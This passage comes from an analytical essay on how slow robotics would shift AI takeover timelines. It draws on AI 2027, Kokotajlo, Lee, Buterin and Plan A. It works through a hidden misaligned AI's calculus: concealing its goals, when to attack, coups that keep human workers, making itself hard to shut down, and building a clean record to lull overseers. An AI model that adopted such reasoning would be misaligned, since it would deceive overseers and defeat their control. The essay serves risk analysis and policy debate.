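Only Cotra and Lee are forecasting the same event. Both count from the time of their debate, whereas the estimates in AI 2027 and from Douthat start from the arrival of a superintelligence or its design. Someone who expected superintelligence in the 2070s could agree with Lee's median and still think the robots would take only two more years.

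Lee, however, has said that he wouldn't be surprised if AIs had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but that they would then lack bodies. He gives AI less than a 10% chance of becoming self-sufficient within twenty years, so if the minds do arrive within ten, he must expect the bodies to take at least another decade. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He also sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

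Cotra assumes in her forecast of ten years that companies will automate physical work and software in parallel, as they are already trying to do, and that AIs will become much more intelligent. The forecast covers any route to self-sufficiency, including self-replicating machines.

Android Dreams is more optimistic than Lee but has a similar gap between the first capable robot and very large numbers of them. Its author's announcement, quoted in *Research Notes*, predicts "EGI by 2031 and more robots than humans by 2045". EGI, or embodied general intelligence, is a robot model with all the capabilities of a human. In the scenario, companies automate narrow tasks from 2026 to 2030, and humanoids spread through manufacturing and farming between 2027 and 2032. Robots running the general model then spread to mining, construction, healthcare and homes. The author expects the growth of robots that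 build robots to take 10 to 15 years from 2025 to become self-reinforcing, because raw materials, factory design and human labour slow it.

But the scenario puts superintelligence after 2045, once the robots are everywhere, whereas in AI 2027 superintelligence comes before the robots. The scenario's fourteen years from the first general robot to an automated economy therefore describe what human companies might do with human-level AI. A superintelligence might take less time. If Kokotajlo's factor of five applied to the whole period, it would shrink to just under three years.

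### What would change their minds

Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would expect to see in the next two or three years if the ten-year forecast were on track. Their answers overlap a good deal.

Cotra would track improvements in robot hands, the number of humanoids produced, and benchmarks for general-purpose robots. Google DeepMind has shown robots coping with small changes in their surroundings, and she expects that technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years. If it stagnated, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. She would also look for machines, whether humanoid or specialised, taking over more tasks in chip factories and power production. If they didn't, she would conclude that progress was slower than she had thought.

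Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines with a person beside them, so he pays particular attention to humanoids. He would watch their number, abilities, cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in their number would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". If robotics advanced quickly but few humanoids appeared, he would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role. If employers could put humanoids into a growing share of jobs, he could imagine the robots taking over all the work after a decade or so.

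Shipments of humanoids in 2026 support Cotra's forecast, having grown about fivefold in a year by IDC's count. At that rate, they would reach a million a month in a little over three years, without a war or a superintelligence. However, robots bought for laboratories or trade fairs don't replace any workers. A better test of Cotra's forecast against Lee's would be to compare the hours of paid work that humanoids do without a person standing by with the hours people spend repairing them. If the hours of work rise much faster than the hours of repair over the next two or three years, Lee's main reason for expecting a fifty-year wait will no longer hold.

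## How later robots would move the takeover date

The date of the open move, when the AI stops pretending to cooperate, is the sum of three terms:

date of the open move = date of superintelligence + robot build-up + further wait

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, the robot build-up takes about two years, and the AI waits about half a year more, until it runs short of land, which puts the takeover in mid-2030. If the build-up took only one year, the low end of the estimate, the AI would wait a year and a half afterward, and the takeover date would be the same.

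The next table changes only the length of the build-up.

| Robot build-up | Loss of control | Self-sufficiency | Open move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (AI 2027) | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| 5 years | End of 2027 | End of 2032 | Mid-2033 |
| 10 years | End of 2027 | End of 2037 | Mid-2038 |
| 20 years | End of 2027 | End of 2047 | Mid-2048 |

Later robots wouldn't change the date of loss of control, because Agent-5 gets out of human control without them. If the robots took twenty years, people would live about eighteen years longer than in the scenario, but they would still have only until the end of 2027 to prevent the takeover. Later robots would also delay loss of control if the AI were safe from shutdown only once it had its own power plants or drones.

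The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines: an AI with some particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point of no return, AI research without humans, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. Slow robots delay the physical effects and, in a story like AI 2027, the visible takeover and the deaths. They need not delay the AI's ability, the point of no return, or AI research without humans.

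The table keeps the further wait at half a year, which may be too short. If the robots took ten years because factories and mines were slow to build, the robot economy would probably also take longer to fill the unoccupied land. If the build-up took five times as long as in the scenario, the further wait might also be five times as long, or two and a half years, which would put the open move in mid-2040 instead of mid-2038.

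### Forecasts of superintelligence

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts for the first term several times. Its main milestone for general ability is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than superintelligence.

At first the forecasts moved later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model published with AI 2027, largely because it predicts less help from AI before coding is fully automated. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project.

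The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both medians earlier again, by about a year and a half, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033, because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. An August update moved them slightly earlier still.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They also thought an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 50%.

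The main reason Lifland and colleagues gave was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which means progress on this measure is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%.

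Their methods date the superhuman researcher to between February 2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of one in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Even if TED-AI arrives that year, superintelligence could take longer. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automation of coding within a year and a 60% chance within three.

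All this leaves the first term close to where AI 2027 had it, if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project decided in August that its forecasts would assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible. A pause, or a law that held back the strongest models, would make the first term later than forecast.

None of these updates gives a date for the robot build-up or the open move. The December 2025 model covers AI software research and, much more roughly, general cognitive ability. It leaves out the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. Lifland adjusts for this by expecting superintelligence to follow the automation of coding sooner than the model predicts, since automated chip factories could supply more computing power. Brendan Halstead makes a similar adjustment, but neither of them forecasts when physical automation will be complete.

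A reader asked under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) how long a superintelligence would need to solve real-world problems such as curing all diseases. The reply pointed to AI 2027 and said the group had put "much less effort" into such predictions because they matter less for decisions. In November 2020, however, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return would happen by 2030. The AI Futures Project counts this among his past forecasts of artificial general intelligence.

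A later forecast for AI milestones implies a later destruction only if the robot build-up and the further wait stay the same length. News reports have sometimes treated a change in the milestone dates as a change in the whole timeline. After the December model came out, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", but the group had forecast new dates only for AI milestones, not for the build-up or the wait.

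*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that progress on quantitative measures was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70–90%. The group was grading predictions about things like computing power and the speed-up of AI research, which are no guide to how fast robots will arrive. The February figure is therefore not a reason to stretch the last two and a half years of the scenario to 3.8.

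### Why the delays don't simply add

If superintelligence arrives four years late, the open move should come less than four years late, because people will have spent that time working on robots, leaving less for the superintelligence to do.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 2026, robotics needs another 20 years of work at ordinary speed before robots can replace human labour. Superintelligence arrives in year S and makes the remaining work go m times as fast. The robots are then ready in the year

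S + (20 − (S − 2026)) / m.

If superintelligence arrives in 2028 and m is 5, people will have done two years of the work by then. The remaining 18 years of work will take 18/5 = 3.6 years, so the robots will be ready in about 2031.6.

| Speed-up (m) | Robots ready if superintelligence comes in 2028 | Robots ready if it comes in 2032 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 2046 | 2046 | None |
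| 2 | 2037 | 2039 | 2 years |
| 5 | 2031.6 | 2034.8 | 3.2 years |

Each year's delay in superintelligence delays the robots by 1 − 1/m years. It also shortens the build-up, from 3.6 years to 2.8 if m is 5. If superintelligence didn't arrive until 2046, the robots would already exist and there would be no build-up, roughly as in *Android Dreams*.

A setback in robotics also delays the robots by less than its full length. If the remaining work would take 30 years at ordinary speed instead of 20, the robots arrive two years later when m is 5 and five years later when m is 2. With m at 5, the build-up would last ten years after superintelligence in 2028 only if robotics were 52 years from completion at ordinary speed in 2026. So the 20-year row of the first table doesn't apply to someone who thinks robots are 20 years away at today's pace. Lee's median of about 50 years for self-sufficient AI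 doesn't belong in this formula either, because it already includes whatever help he expects from AI.

The speed-up has to cover everything, including tests and construction. AI 2027 defines its "progress multiplier" for AI research the same way. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI, counting the time that experiments take. If a tenth of the original time is spent on waiting that nobody can shorten, the rest of the work has to go nine times as fast for an overall speed-up of five.

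Weaker AIs may also speed up robotics before superintelligence arrives. If they make the work go 1.5 times as fast from 2026 onwards, and superintelligence then makes it go five times as fast, the robots are ready in 2031.4 without the four-year delay and in 2034.2 with it, a difference of 2.8 years.

The reason for the delay also matters. Work on robots could continue during an international pause in frontier AI, so the delays would overlap. A war over Taiwan would probably delay chips and robots at the same time. If work on both frontier AI and robots stopped for four years, the robots would be the full four years late.

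### When slower robots make the AI act sooner

All these dates assume that the AI waits for the robots, but a long enough wait may not be worth the risk. In the simple model of the AI's choice, acting now and waiting T years are equally good when the yearly hazard is

h = 1 − (p0/p1)^(1/T).

For an AI whose chance of success is 0.6 now (p0) and 0.99 once the robots are ready (p1), the break-even hazard is about 22% a year for a two-year wait. It falls to 9.5% for five years, 4.9% for ten and 2.5% for twenty, because the AI has to face the hazard for more years to get the same improvement in its chances.

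Suppose the hazard is 10% a year. If robots will take two years, the AI waits for them and makes its open move in mid-2030, as in AI 2027. If they will take five years, it does better to act at once, in early 2028. A build-up that is three years longer therefore brings the open move forward by more than two years.

At this hazard, the AI will wait through a build-up of at most 4.8 years. If the hazard is only 2% a year, it will wait up to about 25 years. In the race ending of AI 2027, the hazard is probably low enough that later robots would delay the attack. In the AI Futures Project's story about competing AIs, Agent-4 expects to be discovered soon, and a longer build-up would give it even less reason to stay hidden.

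The risk of waiting can change from year to year. An AI that faces a 20% risk in the first year and 1% in each of the next nine has a 72% chance of success if it waits ten years, so it should wait. If the risk is 5% every year, its chance falls to 59%, and it should act now. An AI that can quickly make itself safe can therefore wait for robots that come late. If an AI cannot stop other companies and countries from building a superintelligence, its risk may grow as they catch up.

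### An early victory without workers

The AI's 60% chance of success today assumes that it could keep running after a victory, even one that killed its workers. In every row of the table below, the AI has a 60% chance of defeating humanity today and a 99% chance of full success once it has its robots. The rows differ in how likely its machines are to keep running after a victory today.

| Chance that the machines keep going | Overall chance now | Break-even hazard, 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
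|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 22% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 45% | 21% | 11% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 0.06 | 75% | 43% | 24% | 13% |

With a hazard of 10% a year, the AI in the middle row will wait up to 11 years, and the AI in the bottom row will wait up to 27. If the machines had no chance of continuing to run and the AI cared only about lasting success, it would always wait.

Slower robots can make the AI more willing to wait. The further off the robots are, the fewer capable machines the AI is likely to have today, and the worse its prospects after an early victory. Suppose its machines have a 50% chance of keeping going if robots are five years away, but only a 10% chance if they are ten years away. The break-even hazard then rises from 21% to 24%, so the AI is slightly more willing to wait ten years than five.

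The AI could avoid the problem by seizing power without killing its workers. Its chance of continuing to operate would then depend on whether they kept working, and could be high even if the robots came slowly. Such a coup might come in early 2028, but any killing would still have to wait for the robots. If the build-up took ten years, the killing could come ten years after the coup. Slow robots are therefore most likely to bring the open move forward when the hazard is high and the AI expects people to keep working for it. They are much more likely to delay the move when the AI means to kill everyone or expects the survivors to refuse to work.

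### Moving before the robots are finished

The AI could also act partway through the robot build-up. Suppose the build-up takes ten years, the AI's chance of success rises by the same amount each year from 60% to 99%, and the hazard is 5% a year. After accounting for the hazard, the AI has a 60% chance if it acts now, 59% if it waits ten years, and 62%, its best chance, if it acts after four. It would then make its open move at the end of 2031, with the build-up less than half done.

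This works only if a partly built robot workforce is useful. Twice as many drones would probably help in a fight, but robots that can do everything except repair the power grid might not save the AI after it has killed the people who repair it. If a few missing skills could stop all production, the AI's chance of lasting success might stay low for nine years and jump in the tenth. An AI that meant to kill everyone would then have little to gain by acting halfway through the buildup.

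The AI also has to guess how long the robots will take. An AI with a 0.6 chance of success now and a hazard of 10% a year will wait if it expects the robots in four years. Suppose that after three years it learns, perhaps because a robot design failed, that the robots need another six, and its chance of succeeding without them is still 0.6. Six years is longer than it is willing to wait, so it should attack then, at the end of 2030.

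## Who gains from a longer wait

In May 2025, Kokotajlo told Douthat that it doesn't matter much politically if the self-sustaining robot economy takes five years to build instead of one. If the White House, the AI companies and the superintelligences stay allied throughout, and the AIs keep saying the right things, people have more time but no reason to use it. He granted that five years would be better than one and then asked, "how would you turn the situation around?"

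Kokotajlo's argument rests on three assumptions. The AIs must keep up their deception for the whole period. Government and companies must keep depending on the AIs, probably more each year, so that nobody wants to leave the alliance. And no rival can defect, whether by exposing the deception, as another AI might, or by refusing to go along, as a country might. He stated the first openly, and a five-year alliance implies the other two.

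The value of the extra years depends on how likely the deception is to fail in each of them. If the chance is 20% every year, the deception has a 67% chance of failing within five years, so humans gain a lot from the delay. But if the chance starts at 20% and halves every year, because the AI takes over more of its own monitoring, the chance that the deception has failed is 28% after two years, 34% after five and 35% after ten. A twenty-year wait is then hardly better than a five-year one.

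The hazard of waiting also overstates what humans gain, because it counts every way the AI could lose its chance. At a hazard of 10% a year, the AI has a 65% probability of losing its chance within ten years. If half of those losses come from another misaligned AI that replaces or overtakes it, humans benefit in only about a third of all cases.

### Off switches, warnings and elections

One answer to Kokotajlo's question is that people could turn the machines off. Until robots can run power stations, a government that learned that the AIs were misaligned could order human workers to cut the power. Once the AIs no longer needed human workers, the government would have to fight its way into the stations.

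But the shutdown would have to reach every copy of the AI. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that an AI like Agent-4 would escape its data centre and set up contingencies that take effect if its company tries to shut it down. The researcher thinks many countries, such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, would happily host it in return for economic and strategic help. People would still run the power stations there, but their government would want the AI left on.

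A longer wait would also produce more failures to learn from, perhaps including an accident bad enough to change the law. Kokotajlo agreed with Douthat that people regulate much better against problems they have already experienced. He even welcomed some of today's small failures, because researchers can study them before anyone gets hurt. In these cases, companies catch models producing false statements when the models apparently have the correct information.

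The most dangerous failure may give no such warning. In a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo described "hidden failures", such as concealed misalignment, which become obvious only when it is too late to fix them. The MIRI essay does predict many alarms, but all of them ambiguous, with models acting wildly misaligned on some days and extremely cooperative on others. It predicts that leaders will therefore think of the models as difficult employees and ask for better management. If that is right, ten more years of ambiguous warnings could do less good than a single clear warning.

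A longer wait also allows more time for leaders to change. The robot build-up in *AI 2027* spans one American presidential election, in November 2028. A five-year build-up would span two, a ten-year build-up three and a twenty-year build-up five. Each election could bring in a president who had no part in the original alliance with the AI and could reconsider it. Companies and other countries change leaders too.

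A new president would still need a reason to stop relying on an AI that every adviser found useful and that might have helped win the election. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that nuclear weapons are little use in domestic politics, whereas superintelligence is extremely effective at everything, "including internal political struggles". Elections therefore offer the most protection before any AI is persuasive enough to decide them, or while several AIs with different goals are advising the candidates.

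### Rivals with time to catch up

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. The MIRI essay argues that the gaps will be even smaller, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties, and companies publish their successes to attract investors. If the robots took ten years, a dozen companies might each build a superintelligence before the first superintelligence could do without people. The companies might also train their AIs differently, causing the AIs' goals to diverge.

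A secret pact becomes harder to keep as the number of AIs grows. Agent-5 has to reach an agreement with only one other AI, but ten AIs form 45 pairs that might come into conflict, and any one of the ten could tell humans about the rest. If each rival independently has a 15% chance of preferring to expose the others, the chance that at least one tells humans is 15% with one rival and 56% with five.

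That calculation treats the rivals as independent. Companies that copy one another's training methods may produce AIs with the same flaws, and five rivals would then give little more protection than one. The MIRI essay agrees with AI 2027 that superintelligences could probably design a joint successor that divides resources fairly among them. Humans who heard two AIs accuse each other of treachery would also have to work out which to believe.

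### Defences that grow with the robot economy

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My response to AI 2027*, which criticises the scenario's ending and leaves aside the debate about when superintelligence will arrive. In his reading, the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Yet an infographic in the scenario shows cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029.

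Buterin argues that the technology behind the robot economy would also make people harder to kill. If the strongest AI can turn the world's fields and forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He also expects a robot economy to improve manufacturing so much that communities could make many of these things without global supply chains.

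For illustration, Buterin supposes that cleaner air cuts the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, that telling people at once when they are infected cuts it threefold, and that stronger immune systems cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. A disease that passes from each patient to 15 others would then pass to fewer than one on average and die out. He admits that a full biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous.

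He thinks defences could be useful even if they couldn't win such a war, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. Suppose an AI values its present position at 80% of the value of complete victory, and would lose everything if an attack failed. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 80%, so defences that cut the chance from 99% to 75% would deter it.

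But an AI that sees defences coming may also have a reason to hurry. In the simple model of the AI's choice, which gives no value to keeping its present position, an AI with a 0.6 chance of success now and a 0.99 chance in five years will wait at any hazard up to 9.5% a year. If it expects new defences to limit its later chance to 0.7, it will wait only if the hazard is below about 3% a year. People would be safer if they could install the defences before the AI had a good chance of winning.

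Buterin says his argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on choices governments make in the next few years.

He is more hopeful than most experts about defending against hacking. If everyone has access to superhuman bug-finders, developers can find the flaws in a program before they release it. If a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, he adds, superintelligence must be weaker than AI 2027 assumes. Against manipulation, he wants people to have their own AIs that run locally and are loyal to them. A persuasive superintelligence would then face a person helped by a "slightly less" superintelligent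 adviser.

All of this requires a second-strongest AI that works for people. In the race ending, that AI belongs to DeepCent and secretly sides with Agent-5, so it has no reason to install good filters. Buterin is right that a large lead in technology should be examined, but the humans in AI 2027 are in trouble mainly because misaligned AIs control both sets of advanced tools.

Buterin says his argument becomes more compelling the longer AI timelines are, meaning the later superintelligence comes. If superintelligence arrives on schedule and only the robots are late, the machines that would make and install new defences are late too. But ordinary factories already make air filters and human electricians can fit them, while an AI that needs millions of new robots has no such head start. A long build-up should therefore favour simple defences, if people think they are worth buying.

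### What the AI can do with the same years

A hidden AI may use the extra time better than people do because it knows what it is preparing for. It can begin by making itself hard to remove. Suppose a government department has staff who can do its work without AI, and each year 10% of those remaining retire or forget how. The department would have 59% of them left after five years, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. Switching the AI off would be inconvenient at first, but eventually it might leave the department unable to function.

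The MIRI essay expects people to grow attached to AI as well as dependent on it. It predicts that much of the population will consider an AI a good friend or romantic partner, and that opponents of AI will become a minority and then fall silent for fear of ostracism. Some people will also want AIs to have rights and be set free. With a few more years, such a movement might win legal protections for AIs, which would make it harder for a government to shut one down on suspicion alone.

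Armed forces have reason to adopt AI long before humanoid robots are ready. Kokotajlo told Douthat that if one country used its superintelligence freely while another kept its own locked up, the first would have complete technological dominance after about a year and might be able to defeat the other's nuclear deterrent. Neither government would want to wait ten years for robots before using its AI. In the meantime, the AI could take over planning, intelligence and the control of existing weapons.

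Buterin thinks the main source of AI risk is people close to the military, and expects them to push for exemptions from any treaty that limits advanced chips. He also warns against protecting the world through one dominant AI with universal surveillance, because a powerful misaligned AI could subvert that system and use it to attack. He would rather make people and their equipment harder to harm ("armor the sheep") than hunt down attackers.

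Finally, a longer wait for robots gives the AI time to build up a clean record, which can make officials more confident in it than they should be. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 30% chance that it is misaligned, and believe that a misaligned AI would have a 20% chance of giving itself away each year. By their own assumptions, they should lower their estimate to 12% after five years without an incident and to 4% after ten. But if a misaligned AI would be good enough never to give itself away, those years are not evidence either way, and the estimate should still be 30%.

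### How long people's labour protects them

People could also lose influence during a long wait even if no AI plots against them. Kokotajlo told Douthat that political power today ultimately comes from the people. Even a dictator depends on them, because if he represses them too much they flee, the economy declines, and his country falls behind freer ones. Rulers who live off oil or minerals depend on their people less, which is part of what economists call the resource curse. Kokotajlo fears a similar "intelligence curse" and guessed that within about ten years superintelligences and their robots would supply nearly all wealth and military power.

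*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), develops a broader version of this argument. It holds that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people control them directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them.

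The changes can reinforce each other. A government that gets its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies can spend part of their profits on shaping laws and public opinion. Both effects make it harder for voters to reverse the changes. Nobody has to intend this result, and it could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

A delay in robots would preserve some of this leverage, because people would still have to build houses and repair power lines. But it would preserve less than it seems if AI took over office work first. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and half of all wages pay for work that AI can do at a computer. If AI takes over that work and other taxes make up the loss, wage taxes supply 30% of revenue. If AI then doubles the government's revenue while the wages of physical workers stay the same,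 the share falls to 15%, a quarter of what it was, even though robots haven't replaced any workers.

Physical workers could gain from a longer wait, because every new data centre and factory would need them. Their wages might rise sharply, as wages do in AI 2027's special economic zones. But millions of former office workers would be looking for the same jobs, and many could learn quickly with an AI coaching them through an earpiece. Workers with scarce skills, such as high-voltage repair, would probably keep their bargaining power longest.

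Being needed economically doesn't guarantee workers political power. Several Gulf monarchies depend on millions of migrant workers, who do most of the physical work and have almost no say in government. An AI could also prevent strikes or buy workers off. If it needed only 10,000 people, it could make them all rich and ignore everybody else.

How long people keep their leverage therefore depends on more than when the robots arrive. If Lee is right, people will go on doing essential work for decades, but their influence could fade within a few years of AI taking over office work. They would do best to use that influence early, while governments still rely on them for revenue and soldiers, to secure rights that don't depend on their work. Kokotajlo suggested that a democratic body could decide what goals AIs may have, and that Congress should at least be able to see what they are doing. He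 compared this to the American army, which is strong enough to rule the country but answers to elected leaders.

### Plan A, a delay on purpose

If robots come late because their hands are hard to build, AI research continues, the AI keeps its place in government, and nobody has more reason than before to check it for hidden goals. But a government that chooses to delay can decide what to slow down and how to use the time.

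The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a delay that Kokotajlo's group recommends but does not predict. The group calls it Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to put it off until 2040.

Kokotajlo summarised the plan to Rodriguez as four principles. Governments gain time by preventing a sudden explosion in AI abilities. Companies publish how they train their models and what they are researching. Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a monopoly. The parties keep the progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses they don't start racing again with far more computing power than before.

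In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the two countries could do this without trusting each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones, and move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. They raise the permitted level of AI ability together in the early 2030s and stop mid-decade at roughly the level of top human experts. These AIs spend several years working on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause continues.

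Plan A lets robots become plentiful, so it doesn't rely on scarcity to protect people. Like AI 2027, it uses special economic zones, but all parties to the deal monitor them. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the countries limit growth in robot and computer production to a factor of four a year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots, and demand for more is so high that a permit for one costs around $200,000. In the example used earlier, 15 to 50 million robots were enough to replace the whole workforce of the AI production stack, and under Plan A the United States passes that number eight years before superintelligence.

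The robots therefore arrive early and superintelligence late, nearly the reverse of a world where robotics is slow. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a citizen's dividend. Labour then gives people very little leverage, so their safety depends on inspections, competition among many similar AIs, and each side's ability to destroy the other's new data centres.

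The limits on industry are mainly meant to keep peace between countries. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which America's economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, America's economy would be nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start, and America could easily crush China. The robot cap also makes it harder for either side to rebuild chip factories quickly if the deal breaks down.

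Kokotajlo's group puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He thinks ten years would probably be too short for human researchers alone to solve alignment, but it might be long enough if they could first produce trustworthy AIs of about human ability and then run a billion of them at a hundred times human speed.

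### What Plan A's critics say

The LessWrong reviewer largely endorses the plan but calls the robot cap the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead over America, while America would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer expects a large shock to employment by 2031, so a cap that begins in 2032 would come too late to soften it. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* is also favourable, but asks for more detail on the scenario's robot forecasts.

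Other critics doubt that the agreement would hold. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that a broken deal would leave the world with far more computing power, and so with a faster and more dangerous race than if nobody had tried. He considers this a minor drawback if the race was almost certain to end in extinction anyway. If the risk was only 10%, the failed deal could make things much worse. The LessWrong reviewer is less worried about speed, because researchers would know more about alignment when the race resumed.

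Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. China would build its new data centres in a place such as Canada, and America in a place such as Mongolia, where the other side could quickly seize them if the deal broke down. Each country would destroy its own chips rather than let its rival have them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different problem, that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to allow once everyone can see everyone else's research. A reply to that post accepts that countries would have to muddle through case by case, but says this would be much better than the present situation. The critic answered that leaders in Beijing or Washington won't put their economies at a rival's mercy on such vague terms.

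Nate Soares, whose book tells the story of Sable, doubts people would use the extra time well. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him calling Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But he expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and push ahead. He prefers a full halt, which the scenario calls Plan S. Kokotajlo's group has some sympathy for this, but fears a halt would collapse within a decade or so, or give a secret project time to catch up. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected that millions of expert-level AIs would produce a superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040.

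Timothy B. Lee told readers that the scenario seemed so implausible he wasn't sure where to start, because he doesn't believe superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. Mowshowitz replied that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. The policy researcher Séb Krier dislikes detailed plans of this kind on principle, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him comparing them to central planning. The response defends scenarios because they make writers commit to real claims about the future, which most policy papers avoid.

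Soares's objection is most relevant to whether delay helps people. Both Plan A and the officials in Kokotajlo's five-year example rely on AIs that might be deceiving their overseers. But Plan A starts before any of these AIs has gained control, and it keeps them at a level where guards and rival AIs have a fair chance of containing them. If governments signed the same treaty in the 2029 that AI 2027 describes, Agent-5's successor would be writing the inspection rules.

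### When each side's case holds

| Situation before robots can replace workers | Who gains most from more time |
|---|---|
| Humans still control the AI | Humans, if they also slow AI research and use the time for safety |
| Humans have lost control to one AI, which they trust | The AI, although people live longer |
| There are several AIs, all misaligned and able to strike a bargain | The AIs |
| There are several AIs, and at least one is loyal to people | Humans, if they can tell which one to believe |
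| People discover the deception | Humans, if they can act together before the AI strikes |

Kokotajlo's reply to Douthat fits the second row. In his scenario, the government trusts the AIs for five years, and no rival warns it not to. Buterin's argument depends on the situation in the fourth row, and is stronger if the loyal AI is only slightly behind the leading one.

The last row can change quickly. Once people know that an AI has been deceiving them, each year it still needs their labour is another year they have to shut it down. That gives the AI a reason to attack or offer to bargain right away, so exposure could end the wait within days. People would be in a much stronger position if they had already decided which data centres to switch off and who would give the order.

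If robots come late, it is also harder to tell whether humans have lost control. Humans still have control, however much influence the AI has gained, if workers could cut the power and would do so when asked. They have already lost it if the workers would refuse, or if other countries would keep copies of the AI running. Nobody can find out without ordering a shutdown, and a government that trusts its AI has no reason to order one.
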